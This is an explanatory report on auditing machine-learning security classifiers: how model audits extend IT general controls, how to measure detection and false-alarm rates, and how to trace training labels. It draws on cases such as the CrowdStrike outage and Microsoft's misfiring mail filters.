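# Auditing Security Classifiers: What a Model Audit Covers Beyond Conventional IT Audit

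## What a security classifier is and what an audit of one asks

A security classifier is a model that sorts inputs into threats and non-threats, so that software or staff can block, flag or investigate the threats. The input may be a file, an email, a login, a payment, a face in front of a camera or a prompt typed into a chatbot. A model audit is an independent examination of the model's data, behaviour and maintenance against stated criteria. Ordinary IT audits mainly cover who can access a system, who can change it and how staff run it. A classifier can do well in an audit of that kind and still miss half the attacks it encounters.

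### One file, from features to response

Malicious-file detectors are a convenient example because researchers have published a complete one. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) includes data on more than 3.2 million files, along with trained classifiers and their code.

Suppose an employee downloads a Windows program. The detector examines the file without running it. Extraction code first turns the file into a list of 2,568 numbers, called features. Some are simple, such as the file's size or how random its bytes look. Others record whether certain text patterns occur, what errors came up in parsing the file, or how much time separates its compilation date from the date of its signing certificate. For an earlier and smaller version of the dataset, *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) prints the entries for one real file: 33,334 bytes, 41 imported functions, 170 readable strings,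 no digital signature. None of these values alone shows that the file is malicious, and plenty of legitimate software has similar ones, so the model has to classify the file from their combination. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a specification for testing AI systems, the algorithm never returns to the object itself, so it cannot use any information that the features leave out.

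Joyce and colleagues' model consists of 500 small decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on a file's features (is the file larger than a given size? does it carry a signature?) and ends in one of up to 64 leaves, each holding a small positive or negative number. The software adds up the 500 numbers for a file and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The score is not the probability that a file reaching an ordinary company is malicious, because half the training files were malware and the proportion among the company's files is different.

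The detector raises an alert when a file's score exceeds a threshold that someone has set. For their 2018 model, Anderson and Roth found that a threshold of 0.871 caught more than 92.99% of malicious files while flagging under 0.1% of harmless ones. A lower threshold would flag more of both. A separate setting determines whether the software responds to an alert by quarantining the file, warning the user, or putting the case in an analyst's queue. A false alarm in the queue takes an analyst a few minutes to clear, but a false alarm that leads the software to quarantine a payroll program can stop a business.

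### Learning from labelled examples

A training algorithm, rather than a person, chose the tests in those 500 trees. Joyce and colleagues collected files that people had submitted to VirusTotal, which scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it, and harmless if none did on a fresh scan at least 30 days after the first submission. They discarded files that met neither condition. The algorithm built the trees one at a time from 2,626,000 labelled files from the first 52 weeks of collection, fitting each tree to the errors that the earlier ones had left. The researchers kept the 606,000 files from the last 12 weeks for testing.

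The labels are therefore other detectors' verdicts, which can be wrong. Such labels are usually called "ground truth", but ISO/IEC warns that the term does not imply that the label matches the real world in every case.

The classic hand-written rule in antivirus software is the signature, which in its simplest form blocks any file containing a particular sequence of bytes. A reviewer can read a signature and predict that it will miss any malware without that sequence. But a reviewer learns very little from reading 500 trees with up to 32,000 leaves, so evidence about a learned model has to come mostly from running it on inputs whose true status is known. In exchange, a learned model can catch malware that nobody has written a rule for. According to Anderson and Roth, this requires new samples to follow a distribution similar to the training data. That is a mild assumption in handwriting recognition,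 but in security, attackers have a reason to break it.

Commercial products mix the two approaches. The antivirus engines on VirusTotal combine signatures, looser hand-written heuristics and machine learning, so a product may test well because of its signatures even if its model is poor. An auditor has to decide early whether to examine the product or the model.

### The main kinds in use

Malware detectors and spam filters usually learn two classes, good and bad. Intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic or system activity for signs of a break-in, often learn only what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. Two-class models do reasonably well on known attacks and close variants of them but hardly ever detect wholly new ones. Models of normal activity do better on new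 attacks, but their alerts are hard to explain because the models have learned only what is usual, not what an attack is.

Phishing filters look for emails and web pages that imitate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Fraud models score card payments, transfers and account openings, often while the customer waits. Money-laundering monitors search similar data more slowly for suspicious patterns across many transactions, and bank investigators then decide which alerts to report to the authorities. For an auditor, fraud models and laundering monitors differ considerably because cardholders tend to complain about stolen money, whereas a bank may never hear about the laundering it missed.

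Face or fingerprint recognition establishes who someone is, while a biometric spoofing detector used alongside it distinguishes a live person at the sensor from a printed photo, a mask or a replayed video. The newest kind of security classifier screens prompts to AI models for requests for forbidden help or hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. Its input is free text, and the classifier is often a language model itself.

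### Four outcomes and three rates

A classifier's decision has four possible outcomes, whatever the input. The counts below are calculated from the results of Joyce and colleagues, who tested their classifier on 303,000 malicious and 303,000 harmless files. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it detected 94.48% of the malware.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 286,274 (hits) | 16,726 (misses) | 303,000 |
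| Harmless files | 3,030 (false alarms) | 299,970 (correct passes) | 303,000 |

The detection rate, often called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of real threats that the classifier flags (286,274 / 303,000, or 94.48%). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags (3,030 / 303,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of alerts that are real threats (286,274 / (286,274 + 3,030), or about 99%).

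Detection rate and false alarm rate are each calculated from a single row of the table. Precision combines rows, so it depends on what share of the inputs are threats. Where threats are rare, the same model's precision can be far below 99%. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use unless the vendor also states what share of the test inputs were threats.

### Validation, audit, assurance and certification

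People use these four words loosely, and a buyer who takes one for another can end up relying on very little.

Validation is an organisation's own testing of whether a model does what it is meant to do. It is usually done by the developers or by a separate, more independent team in the same organisation. In machine learning, however, "validation data" means the data developers use to compare candidate models before choosing one. ISO/IEC distinguishes these from test data, which are used to measure the final model's performance. A "validation accuracy" on a vendor's slide may therefore come from the data the vendor used to choose the model, in which case it probably overstates the model's accuracy.

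ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the audit criteria are fulfilled. An organisation's internal auditors can do this (a first-party audit), as can a customer checking a supplier (second-party) or an independent firm or regulator (third-party). Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an outside consultant who works on the organisation's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work.

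Auditors can run tests themselves or check the evidence from tests that the organisation ran. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, base their procedure on checking evidence. This is more efficient where a company has a capable internal team, and they argue that auditors who do the testing may lack the distance to judge how rigorous it was. They also acknowledge that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. For detectors, that protection seems to outweigh the argument for checking evidence, because an auditor who only reviews documents relies on the developer's samples and labels, including any errors in them, and running a finished classifier on a fresh batch of files takes little effort compared with most audit work.

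In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers enough evidence to state a conclusion that raises the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the subject, according to AUASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2017), the Australian version of the main international standard for such work. Accounting firms do much of this work, and specialist AI firms now do some. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives an opinion on the matter itself, while for limited assurance, they do less work and report only whether they found anything to suggest a material misstatement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, proposes a finer scale of four levels. Auditors take more on trust at the lower levels and aim to rule out deception by the company, as well as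 honest error, at the higher ones.

Certification is a formal statement by a third party that an object fulfils specified requirements. If the maker issues the statement, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Certification bodies issue certificates, and accreditation bodies (in the UK, the national body UKAS) check that the certification bodies are competent and impartial. A certificate covers only its stated requirements, so it is not evidence of a detection rate unless those requirements include one.

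### Why the criteria come first

All of these except the loosest in-house testing need something to measure against. ISO/IEC's reason for fixing the requirements before an audit is that the auditor otherwise does not know what information to collect. Classifier audits also need fixed requirements because one model can produce many different results, and somebody has to choose among them.

Results for the classifier of Joyce and colleagues show how much a reported error rate can depend on which files are tested. One measure of error is how often a randomly chosen harmless file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen malicious one. This happened for about 0.3% of pairs on the whole test set and 2.7% for Android apps alone. The researchers also built a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had detected at first. When the malicious files came from that set, the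 figure was 4.6%, about fifteen times the figure for the whole test set. The researchers believe even this type of measure makes the model look too good on such files. All these figures are correct, but a vendor free to choose after seeing them would presumably report the 0.3%.

The choice of threshold matters as much. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a false alarm rate below 0.1%. The table above uses 1%, which means 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless files, compared with fewer than 1,000 at the stricter rate.

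A usable criterion must therefore specify the inputs, the threshold and the pass mark together. For example, it might require the detector to catch at least 90% of malicious files in each file format and flag at most 0.1% of harmless ones, using files first seen in the three months before the audit and the threshold in live use. This meets Lam and colleagues' standard that an auditor can form an unambiguous opinion from available evidence. They also want criteria to be public so that readers of the report can interpret the result. In security, a developer could tune the model to a known test and attackers could study the test, but an auditor can publish the criterion and keep the test files secret.

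### The questions for a model audit

Criteria for a security classifier need to cover five questions:

- What did the model learn from? An auditor needs to know where the samples came from, who or what labelled them, and what the developers discarded. Joyce and colleagues dropped every file on which the antivirus products gave no clear verdict, so their results do not cover the doubtful cases.
- How often does it err, at the threshold in use and on inputs like those it meets in service? This takes in the alerts and misses of the live system as well as a test set.
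- How does it hold up when attackers adapt to it? Ordinary test samples come from people who were mostly not trying to beat this particular model.
- How does it age? Ceschin and colleagues cite a figure that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. The classifier of Joyce and colleagues held up well over the 12 weeks after its training data ended, but did clearly worse on malware families that were absent from that data.
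- Is the tested model the one that is running? Matching the model file is not enough. If someone moves the threshold, every rate in the table changes while the trees stay the same. The extraction code matters too: Joyce and colleagues had to replace the software library that parsed Windows files for the earlier datasets, because it tied users to outdated versions, and a different parser can give the same file different features and so a different score.

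## What a conventional IT audit checks, and what changes for a model

IT auditors already deal with questions like whether the tested model is the one running. Most of their work carries over to a classifier, as long as they treat a retrained model or an edited threshold as a change to the system.

### General controls, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

IT general controls come from financial auditing. An accountant who relies on a total from a sales system needs to know that nobody could have tampered with the system unnoticed. ICAEW's *ISA 315 the entity's IT systems and related risks*, from an English accountancy body, lists managing access, changes and operations as the processes to examine. The Australian text of the same standard, from AUASB (2021), gives more detail. Its change controls cover how staff design, program and test a change and move it into live use. Separation of duties keeps the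 access to write a change separate from the access to release it. Operations controls cover who can schedule jobs, who monitors whether they finish, and backup. ISACA's *Are IT General Controls Outdated?*, from the main professional association for IT auditors, describes the standard's list as a suggested basic set from which auditors choose to suit the application and its environment.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's report on a service provider, written for the provider's customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, and its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023) says they are used to evaluate controls in the five areas named in the title. Only security is required, and the provider chooses which of the others to include. Applying the criteria takes judgement,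 and AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) provides "points of focus" under each one to help. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* highlights points from the 2022 revision, including that nobody should approve or test their own change and that software patches need prompt testing, approval and verification.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation assesses its risks, selects controls to address them, and explains its selection in a statement of applicability. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls to choose from, including access control, change management, logging, backup, and the separation of development, test and live environments. A certification body audits the organisation before issuing a certificate, visits again each year, and repeats the full audit every three years.

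### What evidence auditors take and what they conclude

To test change approval, an auditor first asks staff how changes reach the live system. The auditor then extracts a list of every change in the period from the deployment tool, since staff might leave some out, and picks perhaps 25. Each should have a request, a test result and an approval from someone other than the author, all dated before the release. For access, the auditor compares the list of accounts with the list of current employees and checks how quickly people who left lost their access. For backups, the auditor asks for a record of a successful restoration, since an untested backup may not work. The auditor also checks that logs are kept, that administrators cannot erase them, and that someone reads them.

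During these checks, the auditor rarely runs the program to see whether its answers are right, and the audit's conclusions reflect this. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* says that the auditor in a SOC 2 report evaluates "the design and operating effectiveness of controls". A type 1 report covers design on a single date, and a type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. In both, the auditor judges the controls against the commitments the provider has made to its customers. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that a management system meets the standard within a stated scope, which may leave out the team that trains the models. A financial auditor usually gives no separate opinion on general IT controls. AUASB's *ASA 315 and the Auditor's Responsibilities for General IT Controls* (2022) treats them as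 one part of auditing a financial report.

### Current guidance on auditing AI

Both large professional bodies now have material on AI. In February 2026, ISACA released the fifth edition of its IT Audit Framework, the first update since 2020, which adds guidance on auditing machine learning. ISACA also sells an AI Audit Toolkit, which it describes as a library of controls from existing frameworks and law, with guidance on assessing them.

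ISACA's most useful text for detectors is a short article, *Effective Change Management to Mitigate AI Risks*, which lists fraud, suspicious-transaction and malware models as candidates for an audit's scope. It recommends that only approved retraining go live, that staff first test the updated model on known data and scenarios, and that they record the model version, input and output. If a model misclassifies a transaction, an investigator could then trace the error to, say, version 4.2 and its training data up to September 2024.

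The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* (2024) for internal auditors. It covers governance, management and internal audit's own role, and includes a starter checklist and advice on evaluating controls over data, algorithms and cybersecurity. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announced accompanying questionnaires for management, risk managers, audit committees and boards. Judging by their publishers' descriptions, these are guides to governance and controls, so an auditor who wants a pass mark for a detector will probably have to supply one.

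### Control by control

| Control | Usual evidence | Equivalent for a security classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Account lists, leavers' dates, administrator rights | Also: who can query the model and see its scores, who can add or label training data, who can replace the model file |
| Change approval | Tickets with test results and sign-off | The same for every retraining, threshold edit, allowlist entry, feature-code update and supplier's model update |
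| Separation of duties | Programmers cannot release their own code | Whoever trains the model neither picks the final test set nor approves the release |
| Integrity | Checksums or signatures on released software | A signed record tying the tested model, feature code, threshold and lists to the deployed ones |
| Inventory | Lists of hardware and software components | Also: base models, training datasets and sources of labels |
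| Data conversion | Record counts before and after a migration | The same inputs give the same features under the old and new extraction code |
| Operations | Job schedules, alerts when a job fails | Also: alert rate, spread of scores, share of inputs that skip the model or time out |
| Logging | Who did what, and when | For each decision: score, threshold, model version, response and any allowlist match |
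| Backup | A successful restoration | The previous model with its own feature code and threshold, and a timed rehearsal of going back to it |

The operations row matters because a detector can fail without stopping. Job monitoring raises an alarm when a scoring process crashes, but not when the process keeps running and labels everything harmless. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), asks designers to plan for a spike in the model's error rate and decide how they would detect it, because they cannot rely on the model to do so.

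### Retraining, thresholds and allowlists

In many organisations, the list of changes comes from the system that stores program code, where a retrained model may never appear. For example, a scheduled job might fetch last week's labelled mail, train a new model and put it live, when the only approval on file is for the job itself, from two years ago. An auditor who samples 25 code changes would find them all in order without having examined any of the models.

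If the decision logs record model versions, the auditor can get round this problem by listing every version that made a live decision in the period and asking for evidence that each was approved. Any version without an approval is an exception, however it was deployed. Some models update themselves continuously, so nobody can sign off every update. ISACA wants strict human oversight for those models, such as performance monitoring. The audited organisation could approve limits in advance, test the model automatically after each update, and restore the previous version if the test fails.

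Threshold edits are easier to miss because they take seconds. An analyst with 900 alerts in the queue can shrink it by raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 on an administration page, without opening a ticket. The auditor needs the setting's full history and, for each edit, an estimate of the detections lost and the false alarms avoided.

A threshold's effect can also change while its number stays the same. Microsoft's mail service grades bulk senders by how many complaints they attract, and customers choose the level at which the filter acts. In late 2024 Microsoft redistributed senders across the levels, which made existing thresholds slightly more aggressive. It moved one preset from 6 to 7 to compensate, left a default at 7 because customers had complained of too much bulk mail, and told administrators to adjust their own settings. A customer whose records showed an unchanged threshold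 of 7 all year would still have had a different filter by December. Suppliers' notices therefore belong in the auditor's population of changes.

An allowlist lets certain senders, files or addresses through regardless of the model's score, so attacks can get through even if the model does well on every test. Suppose a model detects 96% of phishing, but a tenth of all phishing comes from senders on the allowlist, perhaps through hijacked accounts at a file-sharing service that someone allowlisted to stop complaints. The system then detects 0.9 × 96%, or 86.4%, and even with a perfect model it would detect only 90%. The auditor should measure detection with the allowlist switched on, and each entry should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date.

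### Who can query the model and who can teach it

Conventional access reviews concentrate on who can change a system. With a classifier, it also matters who can query it, because an attacker who can repeatedly submit a file, read the score and alter the file can work towards a version that passes. The NCSC therefore recommends limiting access to the model and logging its queries. It also warns that details of a model's performance, design and training data can help an attacker, so the auditor's working papers need protection.

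Query limits do little to protect some products. Anyone who buys an antivirus program can test files against it at home without the maker seeing. An auditor should record that as a fact about the product and give no credit for query limits on the maker's servers.

More people can often influence a model's training data than the account list shows. If a mail filter learns from a "report phishing" button, every employee with the button can contribute labels, and so can anyone who has taken over an employee's account. An attacker may therefore not need administrator rights to corrupt the training data deliberately, which is called poisoning. The access review should trace the data back to everyone who can create a label, including outside labelling firms and threat-data suppliers.

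### Tying the tested model to the deployed one

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single byte changes the fingerprint. If the test team records the hash of the model it tested and the auditor calculates the same hash from the file on the live server, the two files are identical. A digital signature also proves where the model came from. The release team signs the hash with a private key, and the live system refuses to load any model without a valid signature. Because the threshold, allowlist and feature-extraction code also affect the outcome, the signed record should include a hash of each.

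Developers often convert a model before release, for example by rounding its internal numbers so that it runs faster on a laptop. The converted file has a different hash, and the converted model may classify inputs near the threshold differently. Either the final tests should use the converted file, or the auditor should run a fixed set of inputs through both versions and compare the scores. With a hosted filter, the customer has no file to hash. Sending the same few hundred messages through it every week and comparing the results would reveal many unannounced changes, though not their cause.

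A bill of materials lists a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two common formats for software, both have fields for models and datasets. An organisation that learns of a fault in an open-source base model or a supplier's labels can use the list to find which of its detectors were built with that component. None of these measures shows how good a model is. A valid signature, for example, shows only who released the model and that nobody has altered it since.

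### Logs that allow a decision to be repeated

Many security products log only their alerts, which is enough to investigate those alerts but not to find what the model missed. The log should also include the inputs the model passed, or a random sample of them if there are too many, and it should record the score as well as the verdict. With scores, an auditor can work out how many more alerts a threshold of 0.7 would have raised last month.

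If the organisation also keeps the inputs, or at least their features, the auditor can repeat individual decisions. The auditor draws 25 decisions from the log, loads the recorded model version and checks that it returns the recorded scores. A mismatch means the log, the version record or the stored model is wrong. Keeping people's mail raises privacy problems, so someone with authority beyond the security team needs to set the retention period.

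### A phishing filter that passes everything

In an invented example, a company's phishing filter reads the text and links of incoming mail. An IT auditor examines the period from January to June. All 12 people who left the security team lost their access within a day. Each of the six monthly retrainings has a ticket, a test result above the required 95% and an approval from a second person. The live model's hash matches that of the tested model. In a rehearsal, staff restored the previous model in 20 minutes. The logs are complete, including scores and model versions. The auditor finds no exceptions.

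In June, attackers begin putting their links into QR codes, which are images, so the filter doesn't detect them. That month, 600 of 1,000 phishing messages use QR codes.

| Phishing in June | Messages | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older kinds | 400 | 384 | 96% |
| QR codes | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 474 | 47.4% |

Each approval relied on a test using 10,000 phishing messages from the previous year, and the 96% on June's ticket was correct for those messages. ISACA's advice to test on known data would not have helped, because such tests are meant to catch a model that has become worse at what it used to do, and this model had not.

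The company could tighten its change control so that every retraining requires a test on phishing from the last 30 days, including messages that people found without the filter's help. The next retraining would then fail that test. But a filter that nobody retrains would never be tested, because change control starts only when somebody changes the system, and in this case the change was in what the attackers did.

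### The CrowdStrike outage

Ordinary controls can also fail at what they are meant to do. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update for Falcon, its software that monitors computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *PIR Executive Summary* (2024), Windows machines that were online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC and ran version 7.11 or later received the update and crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports disruption at hospitals and airlines and cites Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million devices were affected.

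CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template that defined 21 input fields when the code feeding it supplied only 20. The company had added the template in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to talk to each other. The mismatch did no harm for months because every detection rule written for the template had a wildcard in field 21, meaning "accept anything", so the software never read that field. One of two new rules on 19 July contained a specific condition for field 21. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its data in memory and crashed the operating system.

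Several checks had missed the mismatch. Automated testing used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with the wildcard. A stress test and the first few live deployments also succeeded. The program that validated new rules assumed that 21 inputs would arrive, so it approved the faulty rule. At the time, CrowdStrike did not run each new rule in the component that would interpret it on customers' machines, or release such rules in stages.

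Basic change control requires testing a change in the form in which it will run, then releasing it to a few machines before the rest. An auditor would not have found the weakness by sampling past updates, because each would have passed the validator and caused no harm. The weakness was in the design, which allowed one automated check to release an update to every eligible machine, and an auditor would have had to ask about that directly.

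How closely a company checks a change depends partly on how it classifies the change. CrowdStrike put each full version of its Windows software through Microsoft's certification programme, along with the update files current at the time. It released later update files outside that process. The company describes these files as "configuration data", not code or a driver. Many organisations would also classify a threshold or an allowlist as configuration data.

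The faulty update contained what CrowdStrike calls behavioural heuristics, which it distinguishes from its machine-learning models. The models ship inside full software versions. The outage is therefore evidence about release practice, not about how well Falcon's models detect attacks. The remedies also apply to models. CrowdStrike added a check on the number of inputs, tests with a real condition in every field, staged release with a waiting period at each stage, and more customer control over when updates arrive. It lists a jump in false alarms among the problems that staged release should limit.

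### Microsoft's mail filters

In Microsoft's Exchange Online, an email service for businesses, the model itself has failed several times. From 25 April 2025 the service sent legitimate messages from Gmail accounts to junk folders. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam* quotes Microsoft's explanation that its machine-learning model had classified the Gmail messages as similar to those used in spam attacks. On 1 May Microsoft announced that going back to the previous model had solved the problem. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) and the notice in Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025) give the same account, except that in both the mail went into quarantine. Microsoft did not disclose how many customers the problem affected.

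Going back to a "previous working version" implies that a newer model was at fault, although the notice does not give the date or reason for the change. In a December 2024 notice, reproduced in AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024), Microsoft explicitly names a recent change to its model for filtering outgoing mail as the root cause. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reported that a model had also flagged messages containing Adobe links for two days in the week the Gmail problem began.

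In the Gmail case, an auditor would want to see the approval for the new model and the contents of its test set. An overall false alarm rate could easily have hidden the fault. If Gmail supplied 5% of legitimate mail and the new model wrongly flagged 2% of that, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. Separate results for each large sender would show the fault. The auditor would also ask why reverting to the old model took six days, since a stored copy helps only if somebody has the authority and the evidence to switch to it quickly.

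The audit's scope should not depend on whether a change involves machine learning, because a faulty rule can hold up users' mail just as a faulty model can. For a week in February 2026, Exchange Online quarantined legitimate mail as phishing, and Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) attributes this to an updated rule about web addresses.

The other incident, on 4 September, delayed mail without marking it as spam. The updates in IsDown's *Users may experience delays sending and receiving email messages from external domains* (2026) attribute the delays to the enforcement of an anti-spam model, which was slowing traffic from certain servers. Microsoft put those servers' addresses on an allowlist and switched the model off, then found another rule misfiring and disabled that too. The incident lasted about seven hours, and Suped's *Microsoft resolves Exchange Online external email delays* (2026) confirms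 that it is closed. These three emergency changes weakened filtering, so an auditor would look for evidence that Microsoft later reviewed them and for the date it removed the addresses from the allowlist.

### How far existing controls reach

Much of the above supports the view that auditors need to interpret their existing controls more broadly rather than adopt a new discipline. ISACA asks for AI changes to get "the same rigor as traditional application change management, if not more". Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports that COSO, which publishes the most widely used framework for internal control, issued guidance in February 2026 that applies the framework's five existing components to generative AI. The SOC 2 criteria are also flexible. A public comment on the rules of CPPA, California's privacy regulator, calls the criteria "outcome-based", and nothing in them prevents an auditor from counting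 a retraining as a change.

This view is right for much of the work. Access, approvals, version records, staged release and recovery add items to the auditor's lists but require almost no new methods. These controls address the failures at CrowdStrike and Microsoft, and an organisation that lacks them gains little from a sophisticated test of its model, because it cannot tell which model the result applies to. A separate AI audit that repeated the checks on these controls would waste money.

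It holds less well for retraining. Nair (2026), in *The Shared Language Needed to Secure and Govern AI Systems*, argues that the threat model changes with every retraining and that auditors need some grasp of statistics to judge the evidence. Approving a code change usually means checking it against a specification. A retrained model has no line-by-line specification, so the approval is only as reliable as the test behind it, and an auditor who cannot assess the test set can confirm only that someone signed off.

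Whether a SOC 2 audit covers error rates depends on what the provider chooses to include and promise. Processing integrity, one of the optional SOC 2 categories, concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised to meet the provider's objectives. A mail-security company could include it and promise its customers a 95% detection rate on phishing from the last 30 days. To check that promise, the auditor would have to carry out a model audit as part of the SOC 2 work, obtaining recent attacks with reliable labels, running them through the classifier at its live settings and counting the misses. A company that promises only to "use machine learning to help protect against phishing" can get a clean report even if its detection rate is 47%.

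## Tracing the training data and its labels

An auditor needs reliably labeled attacks to check a promised detection rate, and the model needs reliable labels to learn from. If the training and test sets contain the same labeling errors, a model can repeat them and still score well. Data lineage is the record of where each sample came from, how it got its label and what the developers did to it. In a lineage check, the auditor compares that record with the data.

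### Checking a sample of the training set

The auditor first obtains the list of samples in the exact training set behind the live model, since developers usually keep several versions. From that list the auditor draws perhaps 300 at random, and adds some from small groups that a random draw would mostly miss, such as a rare file format or a minor supplier. For each sample, the auditor then takes these steps:

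1. Trace it to its source, such as a supplier's delivery, a customer's report or a public repository. If the original still exists, compare its hash with that of the stored copy.
2. Confirm the dates. The day somebody first saw the file, the day the organisation collected it and the day it got its label may be years apart.
3. Read the licence or contract and check that it allows training. With email, check the legal basis for using people's messages too.
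4. Repeat the transformations. Run the recorded steps, such as unpacking, removing names and extracting features, on the original and compare the result with the row the model learned from.
5. Find out who or what assigned the label and under which rule. Then ask an analyst who cannot see the label to judge the sample afresh.

If all 300 random samples pass, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the training set has a fault that these steps would catch. But these samples all come from the training set, so they cannot show what the developers left out. The auditor should also trace files forwards from their source, for example by taking 50 files from a supplier's delivery and checking that each is either in the training set or has a recorded reason for being left out.

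The auditor should search the whole training and test sets for duplicates, because a computer can compare every hash quickly. Matching hashes reveal only exact copies. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends techniques such as fuzzy matching and clustering to find near-duplicates. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 malicious test files are near-copies of training files, and the model detects 99% of those and 70% of the rest. The reported detection rate is 75.8%, but the rate on files that are new to the model is 70%. The higher figure has some value because attackers reuse code, but the auditor should report the two groups separately.

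Tracing the data and its labels is much easier if the organisation kept good records from the start. The NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only log of changes to the data, so that nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. Whoever revises a dataset signs the revision. If developers permanently alter a sample, say by cropping an image, they store the result as a new entry and document the change. The guidance also treats missing metadata as a risk, so an auditor can reasonably count a sample with no known source as an exception even if its label looks right.

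### Labels from counting antivirus engines

The fifth step is often the hardest, because nobody knows the true label for most security data. Employees report some phishing emails and delete the rest unread. An expert may need hours to work out what one program does, and a training set may contain a million programs. Developers of malware detectors therefore often count how many of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flag a file, and label it malicious if the count reaches a cut-off.

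In *MH-1M*, Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,340,515 Android apps this way. They based the cut-off on their earlier work, in which they made eight versions of a dataset and trained a model on each. The versions required between one and eight engines to flag an app before it counted as malware. Higher cut-offs made the labels more trustworthy but considerably reduced the models' detection rates. The researchers recommend a cut-off of four engines.

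Each version of the dataset had its own labels, so a model's score showed how well it reproduced that version's cut-off. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that a cut-off of four is closest to the truth. MH-1M counts an app with three detections as harmless and one with four as malware. Other researchers use different cut-offs. Joyce and colleagues required five detections and would have discarded a file with exactly four as doubtful.

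Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a threat. About half of the malware in MH-1M is adware, which shows unwanted advertisements. A bank might want its detector to block adware on staff phones, while an app store might tolerate some of it. The auditor should compare the dataset's definition of malware with the one in the audit criteria, since a model can match its labels perfectly and still block the wrong apps.

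The date of the scan also matters. An earlier tool by the same group used VirusTotal's stored results, which were several years old for many apps. The newer tool requests a fresh scan and typically waits 24 hours for the result. According to Bragança and colleagues, one standard access key allows fewer than 200 of these scans a day, so rescanning all of MH-1M with a single key would take more than 18 years. A developer without a larger contract therefore has a strong reason to accept old labels.

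### Malware that no engine flags

No cut-off can identify malware that every antivirus engine misses. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used technical reports by security companies and independent analysts, instead of antivirus votes, to label 8,172 Android apps as malicious. Some samples of the Gigabud malware family had no antivirus detections at all, although the median for that family was 24.

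Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *MASCOT*, found a larger share of undetected malware among programs whose source code was on GitHub. They uploaded 1,161 C and C++ programs to VirusTotal, and 9.9% were not detected by any engine. They had judged the programs malicious from the descriptions that accompany the code. These descriptions are also weak labels, since an author may overstate how well a program works. The 9.9% is good evidence that undetected malware is fairly common, but not a reliable estimate of how much malware antivirus engines miss in general.

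In *MALET & Katalina*, Attigah and Igbe (2026) collected 44,457 Mac files that no antivirus engine had flagged, but did not treat them all as harmless. Engines can miss malicious files. In one case, 14 engines flagged a malicious program built for newer Macs, but none flagged the same program built for Intel processors. Attigah and Igbe therefore looked for other evidence, such as a trusted publisher's signature or a record that the file had passed Apple's malware checks, and were confident that 25,835 of the files were harmless. The other 18,622 may be mostly harmless too, but nobody has shown it.

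Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days before assigning labels, which gives antivirus engines time to update their detections. A month is far too short for some files. Attigah and Igbe describe a malicious sample that was on VirusTotal for more than 15 months before any engine detected it.

These misses distort the test results as well as the training. If a test set labels undetected malware as harmless, flagging it counts as a false alarm and missing it counts as a correct result, so the better detector can score worse. An auditor can estimate this effect by having analysts examine a random sample of the supposed false alarms.

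### When engines agree and are wrong

Counting engines works best if they make their mistakes independently. Bai and colleagues found that they often do not, at least when naming malware families. Two standard tools combine the engines' names for a file into a single family name. Of the 7,243 samples that both tools named, 25.38% got the same name from both tools but a different one in the expert reports. The reports can also be wrong. Kaspersky and IBM had given one sample different names, and Bai and colleagues dropped it because they could not tell which was right.

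They then trained two classifiers to name families. Accuracy was about 97% with expert labels but about 60% at best with labels from the engines, and about 44% when the labels came from a single engine. Some of that loss is only a difference in names, because the classifiers still grouped related samples fairly well.

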